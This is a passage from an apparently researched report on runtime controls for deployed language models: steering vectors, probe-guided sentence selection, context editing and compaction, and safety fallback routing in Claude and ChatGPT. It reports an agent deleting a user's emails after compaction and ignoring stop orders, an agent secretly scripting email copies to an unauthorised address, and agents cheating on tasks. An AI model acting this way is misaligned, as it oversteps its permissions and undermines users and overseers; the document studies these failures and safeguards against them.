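A budget also limits losses only on the benchmarks it includes. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems not used in the selection. Accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Lu and colleagues included GSM8K in their benchmarks and found no such loss. The methods and models differ too much to say why the results differ, but an operator's benchmarks should cover the tasks the product's users do.

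Even a carefully chosen α won't suit every input equally well. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that steering the same layers for every input can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and describes a method that chooses which layers to steer for each input.

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) goes further and adjusts the strength at every token. This kind of steering increases the model's attention to the instruction in its prompt instead of adding a vector, but it can also degrade the output. On mathematics problems with a required answer format, two earlier methods of this kind raised compliance with the format from 79% to about 99%, while the share of correct answers fell from 82.7% to 48.1% with one and 38.0% with the other.

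Kang and Kim's remedy is to check each token against the unsteered model. They accept the steered model's most likely token only if the unsteered model gives it at least a set fraction of the probability of its own top token. For example, if the fraction is one half and the unsteered model's top token has a probability of 60%, the steered model's choice needs at least 30% from the unsteered model. If it falls short, the software steers fewer layers and tries again, and if nothing passes, it uses the unsteered model's top token. This kept format compliance at 99.1% with 86.9% of answers correct, and slowed generation by about 16%. The same check could in principle work with ordinary steering vectors.

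### Steering only the first tokens

A simpler way to limit the damage is to stop steering early. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, October 2026) describes prefix steering, in which the operator applies an ordinary steering vector starting at the last token of the prompt, continues for a handful of tokens at most, and then stops.

The effect of steering can continue after the steering stops because the model's output becomes part of its input. In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, a user asks for instructions to make a dangerous synthetic opioid. Steering only the last token of the prompt makes the model start its reply with "Sorry", and it then refuses without further steering. This may not explain every case. In another test, the vector controlled the format of a final answer that came after a long stretch of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu don't know whether the generated words carry the effect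 that far or whether something in the model's internal state persists.

One study compared steering the first token, the first five tokens and the whole reply on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely and giving mathematical answers in two formats. Steering only the first one or five tokens often kept much of the control of steering the whole reply, and preserved more of the model's accuracy. Steering one token generally preserved the most accuracy, while steering five gave stronger control but preserved less accuracy. Steering the whole reply still gave the strongest control in some settings, so an operator who cares most about the behaviour may prefer it.

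Prompting remained competitive, doing well on positive tone, politeness and the answer format that models already favour. Steering gave stronger control over safety and over the format they tend not to use. For an operator choosing between a reminder and a vector, steering seems most worthwhile when the model tends not to follow a written instruction.

Zhu and Zhu tolerated more damage than Raj, accepting any steering strength that kept at least 80% of the model's original score. They also tested only single replies, most of them limited to 512 tokens, so their results don't establish that the effect of steering at the start of a conversation would last through the rest of it. Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest user message largely determines the model's position suggests it wouldn't. An operator could instead steer the first token of every reply, which would take little compute,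 but neither group tested this against drift.

### Choosing sentences instead of editing activations

An operator can also use activations to choose between possible outputs, without changing the activations themselves. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, June 2026) presents one such method, Future Probe Controlled Generation. The model writes several candidates for its next sentence. A probe reads the activations after each candidate and estimates how likely the finished reply is to show some behaviour. The software keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate, or the highest if the operator wants the behaviour, and repeats the process for the next sentence. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk similarly used a probe to pick the next step in arithmetic.

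To train the probes, Kortukov and colleagues stopped replies after each sentence, had the model complete each partial reply ten times, and counted how often the behaviour appeared. The probes then predicted the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy. Probes trained only on finished answers were much less accurate during the early reasoning. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent a behaviour they have already shown differently from one they are heading towards. Standard steering vectors come from finished answers, so on this view they target the wrong representation. The probe results support the distinction, but they don't establish that vectors built from earlier activations would steer better.

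The method can have large effects. In one test, a small DeepSeek model read stories from people whom human readers had judged to be in the wrong. It sided with the storyteller 69.7% of the time normally and 13.8% with the method. Its compliance with requests that it ought to refuse fell from 70.2% to 29.0%. Other behaviours changed little. Qwen3-14B, for example, followed instructions planted in its input 79.3% of the time without the method and 72.7% with it. The method can only choose among sentences the model already produces, so it probably has little effect when nearly all the candidates lead to the same behaviour.

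Kortukov and colleagues compared sentence selection with ordinary steering on the DeepSeek model, allowing only strengths at which fewer than 10% of extra replies broke the required format. Sentence selection gave stronger control over three behaviours, about the same over one and slightly less over two. It also left the text more natural. Perplexity, which rises when text becomes less predictable to a model, went up in 9 of 12 cases under ordinary steering and in 1 of 12 under sentence selection.

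On gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open model, ordinary steering had a stronger effect than sentence selection on three of the six behaviours. On the other three, it broke almost every reply, while sentence selection still worked. The claim of almost no loss of quality is slightly overstated, since as many as 18% of replies broke the format in one gpt-oss case and 15% in one DeepSeek case. The main drawback of sentence selection is the extra computation, because the model writes several sentences for each one it keeps. The operator must also still be able to read the model's activations.

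### Where steering fails

Some behaviours hardly respond to steering. Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B and found that steering did about as well as prompting for personality traits (90.8 out of 100 for steering, 87.9 for prompting) and for undesirable tendencies such as deception (71.3 and 69.4), but far worse at imitating public figures (51.4 and 89.1). Their explanation is that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply facts, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. This matters less to an operator trying to correct a model's conduct, but the study measured how well steering brings out bad tendencies, and an operator needs to suppress them.

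A vector can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Bas and Novak cite earlier work by Tan and colleagues (2024) in which some vectors did this. Raj found something similar when moving from multiple-choice questions to free writing. Steering shifted sycophancy as intended, from 2.29 on a 4-point scale down to 1.35 or up to 2.77. But hallucination (stating falsehoods) rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. An operator who had tested that vector only on multiple-choice questions would have used it to reduce falsehoods and slightly increased them instead. Steering against refusal reduced it, but steering towards it didn't raise it above the starting point.

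Broken text is the most visible failure. In Bas and Novak's experiments, coherence fell steadily as strength rose, while the target trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined too. Averaged over all their trials, steered replies scored 44 out of 100 for relevance to the question, against about 80 for prompted ones. The average includes strengths that no sensible operator would use, but it suggests how easily a steered model displays its trait instead of answering. Replies may also never end. Raj had to discard 12 of 288 sets of free-form replies because at least one reply in each ran past 4,096 tokens, and all 12 came from the same Llama model.

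Side effects on other behaviours, such as the weaker resistance to jailbreaks that Goyal and Daumé found, are harder to notice because the text still reads well. Comparing vectors gives an operator little help in predicting these effects, even though two vectors that point the same way ought to influence each other's behaviours. In Raj's 1,176 measurements of one behaviour under steering for another, the angle between vectors correlated weakly with the direction of the side effect (0.29) and hardly at all with its size (0.04). The average side effect was small, at most about 3.6 percentage points at the most sensitive depth, but a small average can include a serious side effect, so the operator has to test the behaviours that matter.

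### Use in production

Public accounts of steering come mostly from research, and Lu and colleagues describe putting capping into production as an open challenge. Part of the difficulty is the software that serves models to many users. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents a system for reading activations during live use, reports that the extension points of two common serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, expose only the model's final scores for each token. These programs also process many users' requests in one batch, so reading or changing the activations of a single conversation requires first working out which rows of numbers belong to it.

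Large models also run across several chips, which complicates steering. According to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026), this has made steering largely incompatible with realistic serving of models above 10 billion parameters. The paper presents a design that aims to remove this limit. *OrigaMI* (2026) addresses the same problem with a serving system built to run tools that inspect a model's internals, and cites EasySteer, a framework for fast steering.

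Developers can also shape a model's character through training, which Lambert regards as the core method for leading models. He cites research in which it outperformed steering. But training can't respond to a single conversation that is going wrong today, so there is still a reason to steer at runtime. Anthropic planned to steer Fable 5, a commercial model, without telling users, but withdrew the plan. Other companies may already steer their models, and users couldn't tell from the replies alone.

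## Editing, resetting or rewriting the context

A context edit removes, replaces or rewrites part of what the model reads. An operator needs one to remove a false claim or a mistake that is already in the context, because a reminder only adds text and steering leaves the text unchanged.

A corrected mistake stays in the context. If the model misreads a request and the user corrects it, both the misreading and the correction are part of the input for every later reply. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) calls this context pollution. It cites earlier tests in which 15 models scored 39% lower on average when a task arrived in pieces over about eight turns than when it arrived in one message.

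Most passages in a conversation do no such harm. The researchers removed 111 passages, one at a time, from the model's side of 30 conversations and had the model redo the final turn. On average, removing a passage made almost no difference, and a minority of passages accounted for most of the effect. Ideally, an edit would cut only the harmful passages, but they are hard to find.

### Ways to change a context

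An operator has six main options:

- Append an analysis: add a note on what has gone wrong and leave everything else in place.
- Delete turns: remove chosen messages.
- Truncate: remove everything before a certain point.
- Summarise: replace the history with a shorter account of it.
- Rebuild: replace the history with a statement of the task and the facts the operator has checked.
- Start afresh: discard the history and ask the question again.

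In this example, a customer asks a shop's support model about returning some headphones, and the model looks up the order. The customer then claims the shop accepts returns for 60 days, and the model agrees, although the limit is 30. Finally, the customer admits the mistake and asks again. The table shows the text the model would read before its next reply.

| Intervention | Text the model reads |
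|---|---|
| Reminder | "Can I return the headphones from order 4417? Don't start a return until I say so." Order 4417: headphones, delivered 41 days ago. "I'm pretty sure you take returns for 60 days." "You're right, the limit is 60 days, so they qualify." "Sorry, I was looking at another shop's receipt. Can I still return them?" Operator's note: ignore unsupported claims about the return period. |
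| Partial deletion | "Can I return the headphones from order 4417? Don't start a return until I say so." Order 4417: headphones, delivered 41 days ago. "You're right, the limit is 60 days, so they qualify." "Sorry, I was looking at another shop's receipt. Can I still return them?" |
| Rebuild | Task: tell the customer whether they can return the headphones from order 4417. Delivery: 41 days ago (order system). Return period: 30 days (shop policy). The customer has not approved a return, so do not start one. "Sorry, I was looking at another shop's receipt. Can I still return them?" |

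With the reminder, the context still contains "60 days" twice, once in the model's own words. The partial deletion removes the customer's claim but leaves the model's agreement with it. Only the rebuild removes the false figure, and it keeps the delivery date and the customer's condition because someone deliberately copied them. If the operator had restarted with only the last message, the context wouldn't show what the customer wanted to return.

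### Recovery from false pressure

In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested how well such operations work after a user has pushed a model towards a wrong answer. The experiment used 500 questions from each of two multiple-choice tests: TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many subjects. Seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters took both tests, giving 14 model-test pairs.

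For each question, Shnaidman chose a wrong answer at random in advance. A scripted user pushed for it three times, saying that it "might be" the answer, then that they were "pretty sure", and finally that it was "definitely" correct. The model answered after each push. The user then suggested that the model might ignore this preference, and the model answered again. After that, Shnaidman applied a repair and asked the question a final time.

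The main measure is the gap

Δ = p_after(w) − p_clean(w)

where p_after(w) is the probability the model gives the wrong answer w after the repair, and p_clean(w) is the probability it gives w in a conversation without any pressure. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer 9% without pressure and 92% after the third push. When the user asked it to reset and ignore the earlier preference, the figure fell only to 75%, a gap of 0.659. The same request worked almost perfectly for Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, where the figure fell from 93% to 11%, against 10% without pressure.

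A pair counted as recovered only if its averages met five conditions. The gap had to be within 0.025 of zero, accuracy could be no more than 1 percentage point below the clean run's, and the probability of the correct answer could be no more than 0.025 below the clean run's. The other two conditions required the model to be about as confident as before.

| Repair | What stays in the context | Pairs recovered |
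|---|---|---|
| User asks for a reset | Whole history | 2 of 14 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | Whole history | 2 of 14 |
| System message says to ignore unsupported claims | Whole history | 2 of 14 |
| User tells the model to verify its answer | Whole history | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary | A note that some options came up | 11 of 14 |
| Factual reconstruction | The question, and a note excluding user claims | 12 of 14 |
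| Truncation | The final request only | 14 of 14 |
| Deletion and a fresh start | The original question only | 14 of 14 |

The standard is strict enough to fail some harmless cases. After a reset, Llama-3.1-8B gave the wrong TruthfulQA answer a probability 5.8 points lower than in a clean run, and this alone ruled the pair out. Deletion could hardly fail, because the prompt it leaves is word for word the clean prompt. The 11 and 12 are more informative results, but they come from fixed templates that Shnaidman wrote and that never state the wrong answer as a claim. The "factual reconstruction" contains no facts beyond the question and its options. A model that writes its own summary of the polluted history might well carry the false claim over.

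Removing only some of the pressure left most of the gap. Shnaidman tested this on five pairs with large gaps, keeping the final reset request each time. The mean gap was 0.462 with the full history, 0.408 without the strongest push, 0.278 without the two strongest, and 0.001 with all three removed. A single tentative suggestion from the user, with the exchange around it, was therefore enough to keep the model inclined toward the wrong answer.

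Several controls help explain why instructions failed. A neutral conversation of the same length left no gap, so length was not the cause. Across all 14 pairs, the average gap after a reset was 0.303 when the user had argued for the wrong answer, 0.165 when the context only mentioned it, and 0.046 when the context quoted it as a claim that the model should not treat as evidence. When Shnaidman shuffled the option letters for one small model, it followed the wrong answer to its new letter more than half the time. The content of the claim persists, and a later instruction doesn't cancel it. The model's own replies may also contribute, because it had often agreed with the user and those replies were still in the context. The experiment can't separate their effect from that of the user's claim.

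Adding new evidence to the context can work when an instruction fails. When Shnaidman kept the whole history but added trusted evidence, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%. The evidence came from the benchmark's own answers, so this is close to the best possible case. Still, an operator with a reliable source, such as the shop's returns policy, could quote it and leave the conversation intact.

These are small models by current standards, and every question had fixed answer options. Shnaidman's exploratory tests with free-form answers gave weaker and less consistent results. An operator may not need to edit the history when only the model's manner has drifted, since a few ordinary questions brought Lu and colleagues' models back to the assistant's character.

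### An analyser that edits before each reply

Shnaidman knew which turns were false. A deployed system has to work that out, and AC3, the method in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, gives the job to a separate model, the analyser. Before each reply, AC3 takes these steps:

1. The analyser reads only the system message and the user's messages, and writes a single specification of what the user wants.
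2. It then reads the whole conversation and compares the assistant's work with the specification. It lists what the assistant got right and where it went wrong.
3. The software makes one of three edits, which the researchers call operators. Augment adds the analysis to the end of the existing history. Reset discards that history and starts again from the specification, the work the analyser judged correct and the user's latest message. Rewrite has a model produce a new version of the history, organised around the specification.
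4. If the analyser found no errors, Reset and Rewrite leave the context unchanged. Augment, which removes nothing, acts on every turn after a short warm-up.

The default version, Gated Reset, adds a turn floor, which exempts the first two user turns (only the first in some tests), and a limit of three resets per conversation. These limits save computation and protect conversations that are going well, particularly those with tool results that would take a lot of resources to fetch again.

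The restriction in the first step was essential. When the researchers let the analyser see the assistant's replies while writing the specification, accuracy with Augment fell from 80% to 40% in mathematics and from 53% to 11% in coding, below the scores with no intervention. Accuracy stayed lower even when they told the analyser to ignore the replies. A reviewer that reads a mistaken argument tends to adopt it, so an operator who wants an independent check has to keep the argument out of the reviewer's context.

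The main test, Lost in Conversation, splits a complete problem into pieces and reveals them over several turns. The GPT-5-mini results below cover 18 to 25 problems per task, chosen because the model usually failed them.

| Task | Full history | All assistant turns removed | Augment | Reset | Gated Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Coding | 15.8% | 73.7% | 52.6% | 57.9% | 64.4% |
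| Database queries | 4.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 48.0% | 38.7% |
| Function calls | 34.8% | 82.6% | 47.8% | 52.2% | 61.3% |

Removing the assistant's turns works well here because the user's messages contain the whole problem by design. The floor and cap never took effect in this test, so the two Reset columns describe nearly the same procedure and differ mostly by chance. The mathematics gain is doubtful because, in a larger test with other models, the analyser had often worked out the answer itself, and the gain disappeared in cases where it hadn't.

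Reset also helped when the problems weren't selected for difficulty. On all 107 database problems, with a different model, it raised accuracy from 56.1% to 75.7%. Gated Reset gained 17.8 points, compared with Reset's 19.6, with 41% of the model calls, so the gate's proven advantage is that it needs fewer calls.

Results were weaker in other kinds of conversation. In real chats, a GPT-5-mini judge preferred replies under Gated Reset to replies with the full history 83.8% of the time, but the preference varied with the judge. In tests where the user and the model work out a problem together, most differences amounted to three or fewer problems out of 40.

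In customer-service calls that required tools, editing didn't help. Three models completed 68%, 70% and 79% of tasks with the full history, and 58%, 58% and 72% with Gated Reset. The drop could be due to chance, but it appeared in all three models. Augment did worse, at 47%, 51% and 58%, even though it deletes nothing. Removing all assistant turns brought every model to 0%, because it also removed the tool results, and the agents repeated the same lookups until they ran out of steps.

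The researchers suggest choosing an operator by how well the model performs with its full history. If it performs well and the task depends on tool results, they recommend Gated Reset as the most cautious choice. If the context is badly polluted or the model is weak, they suggest a heavier edit. They haven't tested this rule on new cases, and their own tool-use results support the even more cautious approach of leaving a working agent's history alone.

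The method AC3 calls Reset replaces the whole context instead of picking out individual errors. It removed a planted falsehood in 123 of 126 conversations, but it also discarded most planted truths and kept only five of 66 natural passages. The gain comes from restating the task clearly, so the method is safest when the user's messages already contain everything the model needs.

### Trained editors and edits by the user

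In *ACR*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present Adaptive Context Refactoring, which replaces AC3's fixed choice of operator with a trained router that picks one of six edits, or none, based on the history. It can condense the history into a snapshot, filter out irrelevant passages, correct false statements in place, or roll back to the point before a wrong turn. It can also add a reasoning step, or copy an important constraint to the end as a reminder. A second component carries out the edit. The software keeps the full history, but the answering model receives only the edited version.

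Shen and colleagues trained these two components on 3,800 examples and left the answering model, Qwen2.5-7B, unchanged. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the model gave exactly the right answer 35.1% of the time. The figure fell to 21.3% without the trained router and to 24.5% without the trained editor, so knowing when to edit seems to matter at least as much as editing well. They tested the method only on question answering, and AC3's failure to improve on tool use is a reason to doubt that the gains would carry over to agents.

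Barry and Hines (2026), in *Mutable Transcripts*, let the user decide instead. In their prototype, a user who asked about Ireland's economy but meant Iceland's can switch to an editing mode and say so. A model then rewrites the whole conversation, including its own past replies, as if the user had asked about Iceland from the start. In three example conversations, the rewrite cut the average length from 581 tokens to 238.

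Seventeen people, most of them researchers or software professionals, tried the prototype. They rated it above ordinary chat for clarity, confidence and ease of use. The study measured what people thought of the conversations and didn't test whether the model's later answers improved. Users have an advantage over any analyser because they know what they meant. But a rewriting model can misunderstand the request, and some participants noticed that useful information had disappeared.

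### Instructions lost in compression

The most common context edit is compaction, in which a system such as Codex summarizes a long history to save space rather than to correct a fault. The model usually writes the summary itself and can leave out an instruction that the user still expects the agent to follow.

In February 2026 this apparently happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, who was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to" (her post, quoted by Willison). According to Fortune (2026), this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent began deleting emails. It ignored several messages telling it to stop, and she then ran to the computer hosting it.

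Accounts differ on the damage. Fortune reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. The cause is also uncertain, because the compaction explanation is Yue's own. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, another user suggests that leftover instructions to be proactive were the cause. Yue replied that she had deleted all the instructions of that kind she could find but might have missed some. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored new orders to stop.

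Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b and showed that compaction can cause such a failure. Across 100 sessions, the agent made no unapproved deletions before compaction but made them in 30 sessions afterwards. In one session, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional email. The summaries kept the user's condition in only 25 sessions. The agent made unapproved deletions in 2 of those sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary lost the condition (37%). Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar pattern across seven models, which violated a rule in 38% of runs when the summary dropped it and in none when the summary kept it.

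Estimates of how often summaries drop instructions vary widely. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' broader tests, summaries kept 17% of constraints on average. Most of those constraints were single sentences inserted at the start of long, often unrelated material, and smaller models wrote most of the summaries. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of 269 user constraints, which is probably closer to what users experience. These summaries dropped 6% of statements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone.

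Repeated compaction loses more constraints, because each summary draws on the one before. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one rule on average and the tenth about two, even though the summarization prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. The average loss per summary ranged from 0.51 rules for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The newer models' task scores hardly changed, so an operator who watches only scores wouldn't notice the loss. In these runs the loss didn't cause the cheating, which had begun before the first compaction.

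A more reliable solution is to store constraints separately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, add any constraint to a list and attach the list to every summary. The list captured over 90% of the constraints, and compliance in a two-option test rose from about 54% to 93–96%. Chen also kept the rules outside the summary, which added about 47 tokens, and violations returned to zero. Restating the condition once after compaction was less effective in the inbox experiment, where 13 of 100 sessions still had unapproved deletions.

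An agent may not continue its task after compaction, even if the summary is accurate. KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) describes an incident that OpenAI reported from a training run in October 2026. An agent was writing a document about fitness priorities, and the summary described this task correctly. After compaction, the agent instead looked for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned, then wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address. It never ran them, and OpenAI's automated monitoring caught the case. Zava's *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (2026) recommends that the software reload the task and the agent's permissions after every reset, before the agent can use a tool. This would limit what a confused agent could do, provided the software enforces the permissions and doesn't just describe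 them to the model.

### Errors in the summary and the original record

A faithful summary preserves the errors in a conversation. The AC3 researchers tested this kind of summary on the same 107 database problems, instructing a model to condense the conversation without looking for mistakes. The model flagged no errors by the assistant in 340 summaries, and accuracy was 53.3%, slightly below the 56.1% for the full history. Shnaidman's neutral summaries worked because they left out the false claim. An operator who wants a summary to correct errors has to give the summariser a way to recognise them, such as a specification drawn from the user's own words.

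Any edit also creates a second version of the conversation, and a reader of the edited version can't tell what was originally said. Barry and Hines warn that this makes it harder to establish why a system behaved as it did, and that rewriting may be unsuitable where the law requires a fixed record. They propose previews, an undo function and a version history. In the shop example, a manager reading the rebuilt context wouldn't see that the model had promised a 60-day return period.

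The operator can avoid this by storing the original unchanged and giving the model the edited copy. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that agents can and do keep a full record in storage while acting only on the compacted context. The operator can then undo a bad edit, or remove a flagged request from the working context after a fallback without losing the evidence of it.

Giving the model access to the stored original didn't improve scores when Salle and colleagues tested it. They saved the complete history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a test of reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

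A model can also lose access to the original text after compaction. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a story of more than 6,000 messages written with Claude. After each of four compactions, the model received a system note saying that it could read the full conversation in a transcript file. After a later compaction, it could no longer reach the older text and guessed wrongly at a recent event in the story. Claude reported that its search returned only "content redacted", and a safety filter had flagged the chat. The app gave no warning, and EshAlora had to retell the important events. This is one user's account, and part of it depends on the model's own explanation.

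## Switching to another model

An operator can also keep the context and change the model. A fallback sends a flagged request to a different model, usually a less capable one, so the user can still get an answer. OpenAI built a router for ChatGPT that sent messages from distressed users to a model the company expected to respond better. Anthropic's Claude apps switch models because a weaker model can do less harm with a dangerous request.

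### A flagged request in the Claude apps

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every request and everything the model reads, including files, memory, web search results and material from connected services. If a pharmacology student asks Claude Fable 5.2 to summarise a folder of papers, for example, a paper describing how a toxin attacks nerve cells can set off the biology classifier, even though the student's message is innocuous and doesn't mention toxins.

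The Fable classifiers cover a large share of dual-use biology (knowledge that could serve both medicine and weapons), including toxicology. When one fires, Anthropic blocks the request to Fable and reruns it in the same conversation on Opus 5, a less capable model. The student sees a notice about the switch and a label on the reply showing which model wrote it. The app then keeps using Opus 5 until the student picks Fable again.

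The second model depends on the subject and on the model the user started with. The table combines the Fable rules with those in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Development of leading language models | Extraction of the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked outright |
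| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked outright |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked outright |

Anthropic bases these rules on what each model can do. Opus 5 answers biology questions itself because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so it has classifiers similar to Fable's.

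Anthropic uses a fallback to withhold the stronger model's extra ability, not to forbid the request, so the weaker model may still answer the same question. If the weaker model's safeguards also block the request, the user can reword it. Security professionals and life-science organisations can also apply for verified access, though not for every model.

### What the second model receives

The default is different for developers who call Claude from their own software through its API. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for these developers, explains that a blocked request comes back marked as a refusal, and no other model runs unless the developer has asked for one. The developer must include this setting in every request. The guide warns that retry buttons and similar features often build their own requests and leave it out.

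The second model receives the same system message, tools and conversation as the first. If the classifier fires before Fable has produced any output, the second model writes the whole reply. If it fires partway through, the user can still see the text Fable has already sent, and the second model continues from there.

Some of the first model's work doesn't carry over to the second. Developers who handle a mid-reply switch themselves have to remove Fable's reasoning and any half-written tool call, because either can make the next request fail. The second model then continues the answer without the reasoning behind it.

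Later turns go straight to the fallback model, and nothing in the content of the replies shows the change. To see which model answered, developers have to check the usage record, which lists the models that ran. If they log only the model they requested, they will attribute Opus's answers to Fable, and any comparison of the two based on those logs will be wrong.

In a system with several agents, only the blocked agent moves to the weaker model, while the others stay on Fable. This confines a false positive to one part of the job, but the finished work may combine the output of two models without the user realising it.

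The fallback also needs a second model with spare capacity. If that model is overloaded, the API returns a refusal and recommends a model to try directly. The user gets no answer, but the overload doesn't let the request through to Fable.

### Pausing, switching back and paying

A user who doesn't want a weaker answer can turn off automatic switching in the Claude apps. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and try Fable again or send it to a less capable model. This suits someone who is present and can see what needs rewording, but an agent working overnight would stop and wait.

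Switching back to Fable after a fallback often fails at first because the flagged request is still in the conversation and the classifiers may flag it again. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before retrying. The student in the example would probably also have to remove the toxin paper, because the wording of the request didn't trigger the classifiers.

In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues wrote that Anthropic charged nothing for a request blocked before any output. Anthropic now charges for such requests if its classifiers for biology, language-model development or reasoning extraction block them, but not if the block falls in another category. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that these three categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. A biologist whose request is wrongly blocked still pays for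 that request, as well as for the Opus reply.

Switching could be expensive because the second model has no earlier computation to reuse. Storing a conversation for a new model normally costs at least 1.25 times the ordinary input price. Under the June terms, Anthropic charged a tenth of the ordinary price after a fallback, so a 100,000-token history would cost as much as 10,000 tokens at the ordinary price instead of at least 125,000.

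Developers who run the fallback themselves get this discount only if they retry within five minutes and leave the system message, tools and conversation unchanged. They lose the discount if they first remove the flagged passage. Billing rules like this one encourage developers to pass on the whole history, even if that isn't the best context for the second model.

### OpenAI's safety router

ChatGPT already had a router when OpenAI began using one for safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. OpenAI trained the router on signals such as which replies people preferred and when they switched models themselves.

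In September 2025, OpenAI began testing the same approach for sensitive and emotional conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system might switch mid-chat to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. He said that the system routed each message separately, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that users received no other notice of a switch, which led to complaints.

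The router may have responded to more than distress. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by lex-au, describes an informal test in which the router switched models after a question about the model's own identity and a persona called Nexus. One user's test can't establish that such questions generally triggered a switch, but a rule like that would make some sense, because Lu and colleagues later found that conversations about the nature of AI were among those that moved models furthest from the assistant's character.

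OpenAI changed the second model within days. Its *Model Release Notes* for October 3, 2025 state that an updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, now handled signs of acute distress as well as the reasoning model did. If a user had chosen automatic selection or a model without reasoning, OpenAI would route conversations with such signs to GPT-5 Instant, which could answer sooner. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the same arrangement and says that mental health experts guided the updates.

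The router can't still be running in that form, because OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company has also removed much of the routing for hard questions. It first removed that router for free users and those on the cheapest plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Since August 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers have had one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both quick answers and deeper reasoning (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Those who select GPT-6 now get GPT-6 Sol for both.

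ChatGPT probably still has some form of safety switching after these changes. When OpenAI stopped moving Plus and Pro users automatically from quick answers to reasoning on September 14, 2026, its *ChatGPT release notes* added that ChatGPT could still switch for safety purposes. The October version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* repeated this. OpenAI had dropped the sentence from that page by November, but it had also made other edits, and the omission doesn't show that the switching stopped. Neither the release notes nor the October page named the model that takes over or said what triggers the switch.

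Users can't tell from a worse answer alone that they were switched to another model for safety reasons, because ChatGPT also moves people to smaller models when they reach a usage limit. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, OpenAI answered a complaint about downgrades by saying it may limit access to some models because of account activity. It declined to describe the checks involved.

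### From automatic to optional switching in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, faces a problem closer to Anthropic's. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls this a precaution, since OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model could automate serious attacks. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that the accompanying classifiers might affect legitimate developers and security professionals.

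Some Codex requests appear to have gone to an older model. In *Ask HN*, a Hacker News forum thread about GPT-5.3-Codex, a user posted a log from February 2026 that named GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. One participant said that the switch had happened again even though they had verified their identity for security work, and that the difference in quality was apparent. The log supports the report of a switch but doesn't show the cause.

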